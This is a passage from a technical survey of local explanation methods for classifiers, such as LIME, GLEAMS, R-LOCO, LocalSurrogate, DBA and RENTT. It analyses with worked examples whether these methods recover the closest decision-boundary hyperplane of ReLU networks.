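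Research on the internals of language models has run into the same problem. *AtP* (2024), which estimates how much each component of a model contributes to its behaviour, averages the sizes of a component's effects over inputs because positive and negative effects often cancel. It also defines a cancellation ratio,

1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their absolute values),

which is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For the inputs in the table, the ratio is 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. Reporting it beside a signed mean would show whether a small value hides large effects. The paper did not measure how many important components a signed average would miss.

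Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, use absolute values for tabular data, for the same reason. GLEAMS spreads sample points evenly over the whole input space and splits the space into rectangular cells, fitting a linear model in each. It stops splitting a cell when the linear model's R² exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. The overall importance of feature j is

I_j = (1/V) · Σ_R V_R · |β_j^R|,

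where V_R is the volume of cell R, V is the total volume, and β_j^R is the coefficient of feature j in that cell. Weighting by volume keeps a feature that matters only in a tiny cell from dominating the result.

The absolute values prevent opposite signs from cancelling between cells, but not within a cell. On the square where both features run from −1 to 1, a linear model of 3z₁ + |z₂| − 1 has an R² of 0.97. This passes the threshold, so GLEAMS would keep the square as a single cell and report an importance of zero for feature 2. A stricter threshold would avoid this error but produce more cells.

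GLEAMS did better than LIME on some data and worse on others. Visani and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the absolute value of a feature's coefficient and the loss associated with that feature. Inside GLEAMS's cells, for a neural network on wine data, the correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS and 0.51 for LIME. For a neural network on house prices, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.63 for LIME. Visani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the larger number of features and expect more sample points to help. The measure ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether either method gets directions right.

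### Regional summaries, and LIME on a piecewise model

Amoukou and Brunel replace explanations of single inputs with summaries of regions where the model behaves similarly. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much the prediction error at each data point grows when a feature is left out, then groups points with similar results and averages within each group. They prove that if a group lies entirely inside one linear region, its summary doesn't depend on the coefficients of any other region. Points from other regions distort the summary in proportion to their share of the group. RENTT, a method for ReLU networks, also reports feature importances by region.

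They compared R-LOCO with LIME on models whose active features they knew. The simplest is their example whose output switches from X₁ + X₂ to X₃ + X₄ when X₆ turns positive. It has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. For each input, they counted how many of the two active features were in a method's top two, leaving X₆ out of the ranking. The second model adds squares and square roots, and the third has products of features. The table gives the average share of active features found over 50 runs. LOCO is R-LOCO with the whole dataset as a single group.

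| Model | LIME | SHAP values | LOCO | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 53% | 41% | 50% | 97% |
| With squares and roots | 43% | 30% | 50% | 86% |
| With products | 44% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

On the piecewise linear model, a method that excluded X₅ as unused and picked two of the other four features at random would score 50%, so LIME's 53% is barely better than chance. The package's default settings, which Amoukou and Brunel used, largely explain this. With the default kernel and bins, a sample that differs from the input in every bin still has 41% of the input's weight, so the half of the samples on the input's side of X₆ = 0 gets only 52% of the total weight. The active features' coefficients are then only 8% larger than those of inactive features in comparable bins. The result is good evidence against the defaults but little evidence about narrow surrogates.

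The test also doesn't measure whether a method recovers a hyperplane. Its models are regression models with no decision boundary, the correct answer is the set of features active at the input, and the scoring ignores all signs. R-LOCO's summaries have no signs either, so they can't serve as normal vectors.

Dropping the signs can also hide the regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the counterexample X₂ · sgn(X₁), whose sign follows exclusive-or with the classes swapped. Leaving out either feature gives a squared error of X₂² on both sides of X₁ = 0, so R-LOCO can't tell the sides apart. Adding the signed change in the output to each point's description, as Amoukou and Brunel propose, doesn't always separate the sides here, because that change equals the output. For example, the inputs (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have the output −0.5, so their descriptions remain identical. Grouping points by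 slope would separate them, because the slope on X₂ is −1 at the first and +1 at the second.

In the paper's appendix, Amoukou and Brunel set the slopes of X₁ to X₄ in the piecewise model to 0, 2, 0 and 5, and report that LIME gives X₁ and X₃ non-zero coefficients. As described, this model never uses either feature, so sampling noise is the likely cause, given Garreau and von Luxburg's result. Amoukou and Brunel also use LIME to explain a random forest trained on German credit data at two kernel widths, one half the other, and 20% of the coefficients change sign. This could be because farther pieces enter or leave the neighbourhood, or because of noise in coefficients close to zero. Repeated fits at a single width would help to tell these causes apart.

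### Which methods the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some explanation methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to a feature near an input. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The features' attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
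- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. LIME is not covered; the appendix lists it with SmoothGrad among the methods that do not satisfy the two properties. LIME's coefficients are slopes or comparisons between bins, and they need not add up to a difference in output.

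The proof relies on the baseline including points outside the neighbourhood of the input. For any behaviour of the model inside the neighbourhood and any attribution value for the feature, one can choose the model's behaviour outside it so that the attribution takes exactly that value. A function that increases near the input and one that decreases there can then have the same attribution, so no rule based on the attribution can reliably tell them apart. The class of models must be rich enough to contain the constructed functions, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

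A surrogate with a wide neighbourhood has a similar weakness, because distant pieces also affect its coefficients. But this similarity doesn't mean the theorem applies to LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient of a differentiable model reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, and a narrow surrogate fitted to the score approaches that gradient.

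However, the gradient leaves most of the model undetermined. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. The paper shows that a gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function. This fits the earlier examples, where the gradient at the input gave no information about a boundary piece in another region.

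Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME empirically, on five tabular and three image datasets with ten neural networks per dataset. One task tested whether the sign of a feature's attribution predicts whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but not on images.

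LIME's failures in these experiments may not come from cancellation between boundary pieces, because the appendix defines the surrogate without an intercept. Even a network with a constant output c would get the coefficients c · x/(‖x‖² + s), where s is the sampling variance plus the ridge penalty. Each coefficient therefore partly reflects the input's own value of the feature, which can give the coefficient the wrong sign.

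## Surrogates that find the boundary first

Some surrogates fail because they sample around the input, which may be far from the boundary and closer to other activation regions. A boundary-first surrogate searches for a nearby boundary point and samples around that point instead.

### The effect of moving the samples

In the network with the kink, the input (0, 0) has its closest boundary point at (1.05, 0.35), and the correct coefficients have the ratio 3 to 1. With Gaussian samples centred on that boundary point, a surrogate fitted to the logit gives the ratio

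3Φ(0.55/σ),

because the point is 0.55 from the line where the ReLU unit switches off. The table compares this with the earlier result for samples around the input.

| Width σ | Logit, around the input | Logit, around the boundary point | Label, around the boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.59 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

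At σ = 0.25, moving the sampling centre from the input to the boundary point reduces the logit surrogate's error from 68 degrees to 0.2 degrees. The label surrogate was already accurate at this width, but only one sample in 210,000 around the input had label 1. About half the samples around the boundary point have label 1, so a few hundred are enough.

Fitting a surrogate to uniform samples from a ball around the boundary point can give the exact direction. Here, a fit to the logit is exact up to a radius of 0.55, where the ball reaches a region with a different gradient. A fit to labels is exact up to a larger radius, 1.74, where the ball reaches the boundary's other piece.

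Moving the centre doesn't help when the closest boundary point is a corner. For the refused loan applicant with income 3 and debt 2.3, two boundary pieces with normals (3, 0) and (3, −4) meet at the closest point. Around that corner, at every width, a fit to the logit gives (3, −2) and a fit to labels gives a multiple of (2, −1). The shortest path to approval runs along (6, −1). These three directions all differ, and none is normal to either piece.

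### LocalSurrogate step by step

Laugel and colleagues proposed a boundary-first method, LocalSurrogate, in their 2018 paper on locality. It explains an input x as follows.

1. Draw n points uniformly from a small ball of radius η around x. If any of them has a different label from x, halve η and draw again, until all the labels agree.
2. Draw n points from the shell between radius η and 2η, then from the next shell of thickness η, and so on, until a point with a different label turns up. Keep the nearest such point.
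3. Draw N points uniformly from a ball of radius r around the point found, and query the classifier on each.
4. Fit a linear model to these points and report its coefficients.

The first two steps come from GrowingSpheres, an algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. GrowingSpheres then undoes the smallest feature changes one by one as long as the label stays flipped, which makes the explanation shorter. This last step would move the point away from the closest part of the boundary, and LocalSurrogate omits it.

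Laugel and colleagues state that with suitable settings the search is guaranteed to find one of the closest boundary points. That is realistic with few features, but random directions rarely point towards the boundary when there are many. Suppose the boundary is a single hyperplane at distance t and the input has 100 features. A shell of 10,000 points contains on average one point across the boundary only when its radius reaches about 2.8t. That point is about 2.6t from the closest boundary point, measured along the boundary. If the network's boundary has many pieces, the point could easily lie across a different piece from the closest one. Finding a point within 10% of the true distance would take more than 10³⁸ random points.

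### The half-moons experiment and the fidelity scores

Laugel and colleagues first tested LocalSurrogate on the half-moons data, two interleaved crescents on which they had shown that LIME missed the nearby borders. For one randomly chosen input, default LIME produced a nearly horizontal line, and reducing the kernel width to 0.5 tilted the line somewhat. LocalSurrogate, with a ball of radius 0.3, produced a much steeper line that matched the nearby border better.

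They also measured local fidelity by drawing fresh points uniformly from a ball around the input and computing the surrogate's AUC on them. AUC here is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher output to a random point the classifier labels 1 than to a random point it labels 0. The table shows the average AUC over each test set. For the middle column, they tuned LIME's kernel width on each dataset.

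| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On half-moons, tuning the kernel width did almost as well as searching for the boundary. On the other four datasets, which have more features, tuning barely helped and LocalSurrogate did clearly better. This fits the earlier calculation that default LIME's neighbourhood moves towards the training mean as the number of features grows, although narrowing the kernel also leaves fewer samples with any weight.

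For half-moons, the paper's text gives the radius of the evaluation ball as 0.2 of the largest distance from the input to any data point, but the table's caption gives 0.05. The difference matters because AUC is undefined when all the points in the ball have the same label. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball too small to reach the decision boundary is a problem for the measure.

The classifier in every row is a random forest, not a neural network. A forest's boundary consists of steps, each perpendicular to one feature's axis, so the closest hyperplane has only one nonzero coefficient. LocalSurrogate's sloping line on half-moons follows the overall direction of many steps. It is not the closest hyperplane, though it is probably more useful to a reader than the nearest step.

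High fidelity also leaves room for large errors in direction. Suppose the boundary is a single hyperplane through the centre of a Gaussian test sample, and the surrogate's coefficients are at an angle θ to its normal. Then

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(cos θ / √2).

An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an error of 18 degrees and an AUC of 0.85 to 42 degrees. If the boundary is curved or stepped, its shape would cause part of the shortfall in AUC, so these angles don't apply directly to the scores in the table. But fidelity scores of this size cannot establish that the coefficients are right.

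Poyiadzi and colleagues note that LocalSurrogate clearly defines which part of the boundary is relevant but gives no rule for the size of the ball. In the network with the kink, a fit to the logit is exact only if the radius is at most 0.55, and someone who can only query the network doesn't know that limit.

### Boundary approximation in a learned space

For images, the closest boundary point in pixel space may mean little, because shifting an object slightly changes many pixels without changing what a viewer sees. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with decision boundary approximation (DBA), which has one version for tabular data and another that works in a learned space.

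The tabular version takes the k training points nearest to the input that have the opposite label. It finds a boundary point on the line from the input to each of them by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes, then keeps the boundary point nearest to the input. The amount of computation barely depends on the number of features, because every search is one-dimensional. However, the method can only find points on those k lines.

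It then creates two extra points per feature by raising and lowering that feature of the boundary point by α, and draws its samples as random mixtures of these points. Vlassopoulos and colleagues chose this scheme because covering a ball densely takes exponentially many samples in the number of features, but a linear fit doesn't need dense coverage. The bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for Gaussian samples grows only as d · ln d, where d is the number of features. More importantly, the mixtures make the neighbourhood narrow. The samples have a standard deviation of about α/(1.4d) in each feature, which is about 7% of α with ten features.

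Finally, DBA fits a logistic regression to the labels. It tries several values of α, each a multiple of the distance between the input and the boundary point, and keeps the fit whose coefficients give the direction that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance from the input. This is a better criterion than R² for finding the closest hyperplane. If the boundary is flat and at distance t, a direction at an angle θ to the boundary's normal reaches it after a distance of t/cos θ, which is smallest when θ = 0. *Decision Boundary Approximation* (Vlassopoulos, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, argues that a linear model that agrees with a classifier's scores near an input isn't always a linear version of its decision rule.

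The image version of DBA runs the same search on short codes instead of pixels. The codes come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. The user labels some images with attributes such as "smiling", and logistic regressions learn to predict these attributes from the codes. DBA finds a boundary point among the codes, samples around it along the attributes' directions, and fits the final model to the predicted attributes. Its coefficients therefore describe a hyperplane in terms of attributes, which corresponds to a direction in the space of codes, not pixels, and they depend on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. In the experiment with celebrity photographs, the classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the original in 91% of cases, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues explained only those photographs.

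The classifier in that experiment separated smiling women from everybody else. Over 30 photographs, the average distance to the boundary was 2.0 along DBA's direction and 2.1 along the direction from a version of LIME adapted to the same codes and attributes. LIME's surrogate explained only 33% of the variance in the classifier's probabilities. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that the probabilities rose roughly at right angles to the boundary. If the gradients across the neighbourhood are nearly parallel to the closest normal, averaging them gives nearly the same direction. The researchers add that a surrogate can approximate the boundary well even if it predicts the probabilities poorly, which the formula for R² with a single hyperplane also implies. Both methods gave large weights to sex and smiling and showed that the classifier improperly used open mouths and blurriness.

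Similar distances do not guarantee similar coefficients, though. By the formula t/cos θ, a direction that takes 5% longer to reach a flat boundary is about 18 degrees off. The results for tabular data need the same caution:

| Data and classifier | Features | Distance, DBA | Distance, LIME | LIME never reached the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, neural network | 9 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0% |
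| Accents, neural network | 32 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 32 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 2.2% |
| Arrhythmia, AdaBoost | 279 | 1.03 | 2.92 | 9.9% |

On a flat boundary, the differences for the two neural networks would correspond to roughly 25 to 30 degrees, although they look small. The comparison also favours DBA, which chooses its neighbourhood by the same distance that the test measures, while LIME ran at its default width.

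For one patient in a heart disease dataset, DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive coefficient for heart disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. The classifier was a support vector machine, which generally has a curved boundary. The boundary was much farther away along LIME's direction than along DBA's, so DBA's answer is the better guide to what would change this patient's prediction. Over the whole dataset, the average distances differed less, at 1.18 for DBA and 1.30 for LIME.

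### Gradients taken at the boundary

Someone with access to the network's weights can compute the hyperplane from the closest boundary point without fitting a regression. Wang and colleagues define the boundary-based saliency map (BSM) as the gradient of the predicted class's score at that point. For a two-class network with one logit, this gradient is the closest hyperplane's normal vector. In the network with the kink, it is (3, 1) or (−3, −1), depending on which class is being explained. With more than two classes, the normal is the difference between two classes' gradients, and BSM gives only one of them.

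Their second method, boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), averages the gradient along the straight line from the boundary point x′ to the input x, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change:

BIG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · average of ∂f/∂x_j along the line.

Wang and colleagues introduced BIG because BSM captures only one piece of the boundary. The line crosses several of a ReLU network's activation regions, and BIG weights each region's gradient by the length of the line inside it.

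But BIG returns how much each feature contributes to the difference in logit between the applicant and the closest boundary point, rather than the hyperplane's coefficients. In the original linear loan example, the approved applicant has x − x′ = (0.6, −0.8) and the gradient is (3, −4), so BIG gives (1.8, 3.2), which adds up to the logit of 5. Debt gets a positive value because this applicant has less of it than the applicant at the boundary. For any linear classifier, each value is proportional to the square of the feature's coefficient, so the signs disappear and the relative differences in size grow.

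The multiplication also affects how to interpret the paper's test on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, which used boxes drawn around the main object as a stand-in for the relevant pixels. For an ordinary ResNet50, 87% of BIG's values inside the box were positive, compared with 50% for the plain gradient. But the high share of positive values comes mostly from the formula, because for a linear classifier with an exact boundary point, BIG could never give a negative value, wherever the box was. BIG's advantage was smaller on a measure of overlap between the positive pixels and the box, at 0.38 against 0.33.

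BSM scored almost the same as the plain gradient on all four box measures, although the two gradient vectors were on average 8.48 apart in this network. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary may not be enough to capture the relevant features. Another explanation is that boxes are a poor test of a normal vector, since a classifier may be sensitive to pixels outside them.

Robust training brings the ordinary and boundary versions closer together. The network trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length had the smallest gap between the gradient and BSM. In two networks trained against perturbations with a limit on the largest pixel change, the gap was 2.25 and 1.61, also well below the ordinary network's. The gap between BIG and integrated gradients computed from a fixed baseline also fell, from 17.07 in the ordinary network to 0.69 in the one trained with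 the Euclidean limit. These gaps, too, are distances between vectors and can't be converted into angles.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) argues that an attribution baseline should be neutral between the classes and must therefore lie on the decision boundary. It traces the use of boundary gradients for measuring feature importance back to Lee and colleagues (1997). Such a baseline makes an attribution easier to interpret, but the attribution is still a set of feature contributions, not a normal vector to the boundary.

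### What the other methods return

Several methods search for the boundary but return a point or a displacement instead of coefficients. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) generates many boundary points, either on a grid or by binary search between pairs of points with different labels, and returns the one nearest to the input. The grid quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since ten values for each of 13 features require 10¹³ points. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using Bayesian estimation to choose which points to try next. Both papers aim to produce counterfactual explanations, which describe what change would have altered the decision.

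The displacement from the input to the boundary point is parallel to the normal vector only if the point is the closest one on a flat piece. Suppose a search in the network with the kink follows the line from (0, 0) to a training point at (2, −0.5). It finds the boundary at (1.27, −0.32), on the correct piece, but the displacement is 32 degrees away from the normal vector (3, 1) and has the wrong sign for feature 2. A surrogate fitted to samples within 0.77 of that point recovers (3, 1) exactly. Fitting a surrogate at the boundary can therefore recover the normal vector even when the search is inexact, as long as the search ends on the right piece.

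*FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output the displacement directly, which makes each explanation very fast. The training rewards flipping the label and penalises long displacements. The displacement approximates the normal vector if the network has learned to find the nearest crossing. On half-moons data, its directions were nearly identical to LIME's at most points. That agreement doesn't show that either method matches the boundary, so the apparent conflict with the results of Laugel and colleagues may not be real.

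Some methods keep a regression and use the boundary to improve it. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) introduced CLEAR, which finds the smallest changes that flip the label and checks whether its regression puts the boundary at the same distances. This check would expose a surrogate whose hyperplane has the right direction but the wrong position, such as the one in the loan example that was 15 units from the applicant instead of 1. CLEAR scored on average over 40% higher than LIME on this kind of fidelity in five case studies. *ABLE* (2025) trains its local model on pairs of points that bracket the nearby boundary. If that model is linear, its coefficients describe a hyperplane. But pairs that fall on several pieces of the boundary can still cancel each other out, as ordinary samples do.

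HF-LIME, a high-fidelity variant of LIME by Shrestha and colleagues, replaces the linear surrogate with a piecewise-linear one built from hinge functions such as max(0, z₁ − 0.5). It draws its samples directly from a ball around the input. HF-LIME reduced the average prediction error by 65% compared with LIME. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced it by 47%, so much of the gain came from the sampling.

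HF-LIME does not return a single hyperplane, but a user could derive one by finding where the fitted surface crosses the decision threshold and taking its slope there. Adding up each feature's hinge coefficients instead can give the wrong slope, because a straight slope of 1 can appear as a mirrored pair of hinges with coefficients 1 and −1, which add up to zero.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate, a decision tree whose hard splits are softened so that gradient descent can adjust them. For a neural network with four hidden layers, this surrogate had a higher R² than a linear one on seven of eight datasets. On Californian housing data, its R² was 0.96, compared with 0.30 for the linear surrogate. The method outputs rules or feature importances, and in its theory the explanation is the surrogate's gradient at the input. A perfectly faithful surrogate would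 therefore return (0, 1) for the network with the kink, the same wrong answer as the network's own gradient.

### Is the closest piece the right target?

The closest hyperplane might be the wrong target, even for a method that could always find it. Wang and colleagues note that even a small network has many boundary pieces near an input, and Poyiadzi and colleagues add that describing the boundary may require several points in different directions. One response is to report every piece within, say, 1.5 times the distance to the closest one, each with its own coefficients. This list would include nearby pieces that a single hyperplane omits and prevent their coefficients from cancelling out as they can in an average, but it could be very long for a network with many features.

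The closest piece of the boundary may also lie where no real data occur. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if it is continuously connected to real data, and find a high risk of unjustified ones on several datasets. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) proposes measuring each input's distance to the boundary and its distance to the nearest data points of the target class. If the boundary is close but few such points lie beyond it, a counterfactual just across it is poor advice for a loan applicant.

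Whether this disqualifies the closest piece depends on the purpose. The 2017 paper on GrowingSpheres states that the method is meant to give insight into the classifier rather than into reality, even if the points it finds are absurd. An engineer looking for weaknesses in a network would want to see such points. A search like DBA's, which follows lines towards real examples, would serve an applicant better, even if it ends at a more distant piece.

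Poyiadzi and colleagues object more broadly that different users need different facts. A rejected customer may want to know how they differ from similar customers whose applications succeeded, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. The closest hyperplane could help the customer but might mislead the regulator, because a protected feature with a coefficient of zero on the closest piece of the boundary can still decide the outcome on the next one. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers have proposed methods before defining the problem, which leaves users with conflicting explanations and no way to choose between them.

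Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations, like gradients, are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the function can change. Gradient explanations can also be informative if the user is told that they hold throughout a neighbourhood. By that standard, a boundary-first surrogate should be reported with the radius within which it was tested.

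These objections limit the uses of the closest hyperplane, but it is still a reasonable target for someone who wants to know the smallest change that flips the label. A user can also check a claimed hyperplane with about a dozen queries, by moving from the input along its coefficients, in the direction that should flip the label, and locating the crossing. In the network with the kink, the boundary is 2 units away along the gradient's direction, 1.26 along the logit surrogate's direction at σ = 1, and 1.11 along the correct direction. Anyone who has found a boundary point at 1.11 can therefore reject the first two directions.

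A second check compares the surrogate with the network on fresh samples around the boundary point. If the boundary is flat there and the surrogate's hyperplane passes through the point, the angle between the hyperplane and the boundary is 180 degrees times the share of samples on which the surrogate and the network disagree. A disagreement of 5% means an error of 9 degrees. Neither check rules out a closer piece of the boundary, and doing so generally takes too much computation for large networks.

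## Tests against networks and data with known answers

Testing recovery requires a network whose closest hyperplane is already known. Most published tests of LIME use other known answers, such as the linear function that applies at the input, each feature's contribution to the output, or the rule that generated the training data. LIME's score against any of these does not establish whether it recovers the closest hyperplane.

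### RENTT: exact importances from an equivalent tree

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), an algorithm that turns a ReLU network into a decision tree with the same outputs. The tree's splits check which hidden units are on, so each leaf corresponds to one activation region and stores the network's linear function there. To keep the tree small, RENTT creates leaves only for regions that contain data.

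The importances come from the leaf that the input falls into, and they take two forms:

- The **effect** of feature j is its weight w_j in the leaf's linear function.
- The **contribution** of feature j is w_j · x_j, the weight multiplied by the input's value.

In the original linear loan example, the applicant with income 5 and debt 2 has effects (3, −4) and contributions (15, −8). With the constant −2, the contributions add up to the logit of 5.

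Monke and colleagues compare LIME with the contributions, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show that LIME failed to recover a hyperplane. A surrogate that returned the normal vector (3, −4) exactly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.91 with the contributions (15, −8), and it would rank debt first instead of income. A match wouldn't show recovery either, because effects and contributions both describe the linear function at the input, which can differ from the one that defines the closest hyperplane. In the network with the debt threshold, for example, the same applicant has effects (3, 0), but the closest hyperplane has the normal (3, −4).

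The test used LIME through dalex, a Python toolbox, with default settings. Monke and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 8 and 4 units on two simple functions and six real datasets. They also trained a larger network on forest data, but LIME ran out of memory. The error is the root mean square difference between the two methods' values, including the intercept. The relative error divides this by the average size of both methods' values. For comparison, the last column gives LIME's relative error against SHAP.

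| Data | Task | LIME against RENTT | Relative error | LIME against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | Regression | 0.51 | 153% | 40% |
| 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | Regression | 0.33 | 293% | 55% |
| Diabetes progression | Regression | 0.14 | 332% | 73% |
| Californian housing | Regression | 0.46 | 384% | 221% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 2 classes | 1.28 | 1,696% | 76% |
| Iris species | 3 classes | 0.70 | 2,921% | 160% |
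| Wine quality | 3 classes | 0.99 | 4,532% | 496% |
| Car evaluation | 4 classes | 5.92 | 8,259% | 132% |

Monke and colleagues conclude that LIME, SHAP and a related method called BreakDown fail to capture the true importances. These errors are hard to interpret because a method can be entirely correct and still get a large error if it measures contributions from a different baseline. SHAP's error on the linear function is an example. The network fits that function almost perfectly, and SHAP's values for a linear function are exact by its own definition, which is the slope multiplied by the difference between the input's value and the feature's average. The inputs average about 0.1, so SHAP's values should differ from RENTT's by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on the three features and by 0.5 on the intercept. The root mean square of these four differences is 0.32, and Monke and colleagues report 0.326 for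 SHAP, a relative error of 383%. LIME's values are close to SHAP's on this function, so most of its error probably also comes from the difference in baseline.

That doesn't mean that LIME recovered the slopes. On the absolute-value function, LIME's values form plateaus, as expected from default binning, which gives all inputs in a quartile the same coefficient. With other parameters, the values follow a hyperbolic tangent, which fits the average-gradient formula's S-shaped curve, 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, for samples around x. If the inputs of the linear function are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, binning gives x₁ a coefficient of −0.40, −0.13, 0.13 or 0.40, depending on the quartile, although its slope is 4 everywhere. For an input in the lowest quartile of x₁ and the highest of x₂, the cosine between the coefficients and the true slopes is −0.88. This failure to recover the direction comes from binning,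 which the analyst can turn off.

Monke and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for systematic disagreement. On the linear function, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown mostly ranked the features in the same order, while RENTT neither clearly agreed nor disagreed with them. Ranking the features by signed value would explain this difference. When x₁ is below average, SHAP and binned LIME give it a negative value and put it last, but its contribution is positive and RENTT usually puts it first. For the harder datasets, Monke and colleagues report that agreement between methods depends on the dataset, and they show it only in plots.

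The errors on classification data have another cause. RENTT leaves the final sigmoid or softmax out of the tree, so its contributions add up to a logit. LIME normally explains a probability, which can't change by more than 1, whereas the average contribution of a feature in the car data is as large as 6.4. Most of the 8,259% error could come from this difference in scale, which cosine similarity would have removed.

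A consistency check in the same paper raises further doubts about the multiclass results. Monke and colleagues ran LIME on each network and its equivalent tree. LIME's values for the two differed by 14% on the two-class diabetes data, but by 150–277% on the three datasets with more classes. Monke and colleagues suggest that the explanation methods may be sensitive to the discrete boundaries of classifiers. But LIME only queries a model, so it can't distinguish two models with identical outputs, and sampling noise alone is unlikely to cause differences this large. BreakDown, which doesn't draw random perturbations as LIME does, shows the same pattern, with almost no difference on the diabetes data and more than 200% on the other three. The explanation code may have received different outputs from the network and the tree.

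RENTT could support a better test of recovery. Its trees for the small networks have between 39 and 398 nodes, so one could compute the nearest boundary point in every leaf and take the closest. This would give the closest boundary piece among the regions that contain data, though a closer piece could lie in a region that RENTT left out. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also treats the linear functions of a ReLU network's regions as a form of ground truth, but for feature importances that summarise the whole model.

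### Truth as a one-step change

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use a true answer that is close to a slope. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 128 units on three features, each taking values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was 1 if

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

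The true importance of a feature is the drop in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. This drop is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient at the input, so the correct answer is again the linear function at the input, except where a step crosses into another linear region.

LIME scored lowest of six methods on a measure of overlap between estimated and true importances, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.98 for the gradient and 0.60 to 0.78 for the other four. The gradient's high score is expected given how the test defines the true importances. LIME ran with 1,500 samples and a kernel width of 0.25 on cosine distance, and it perturbed features by replacing them with zero (an occlusion value of 0). Its coefficients therefore describe the effect of removing a feature, not of lowering it slightly.

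These questions can differ a lot, and neither is about the closest boundary. For example, suppose the network's output depends only on the weighted sum in the rule, and the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has label 1.

| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of importance, one-step drop | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Share in the normal at the closest boundary point | 36% | 44% | 20% |
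| Does setting the feature to 0 flip the label? | Yes | Yes | No |

The one-step drop assigns almost no importance to feature 1 because the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1. But feature 1 matters for reaching the boundary, because the curve steepens as x₁ falls. The test's reference answer is 36 degrees from the normal at the closest boundary point, so a method with a perfect score would be wrong about the boundary here. The rule also has no negative slopes, so the test is a weak check of whether LIME gets signs right.

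### Models with one hyperplane

A linear classifier has the same closest hyperplane for every input, and a surrogate with Gaussian samples and no bins should recover the hyperplane's direction exactly, given enough samples. *OpenXAI* tests this case by comparing explanations with the model's weights, so LIME's imperfect ranks on the HELOC credit data are errors in recovery. On the benchmark's synthetic data, Agarwal and colleagues report that the plain gradient scores 1.000 on every measure of agreement with the weights, including signs and ranks.

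Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, object that the weights are a global explanation because they don't vary between inputs. They instead use each weight multiplied by the corresponding input value, which is the same quantity as RENTT's contribution. The objection makes sense if the goal is to explain a particular score, but it doesn't apply to the closest hyperplane, because a linear classifier has the same hyperplane for every input.

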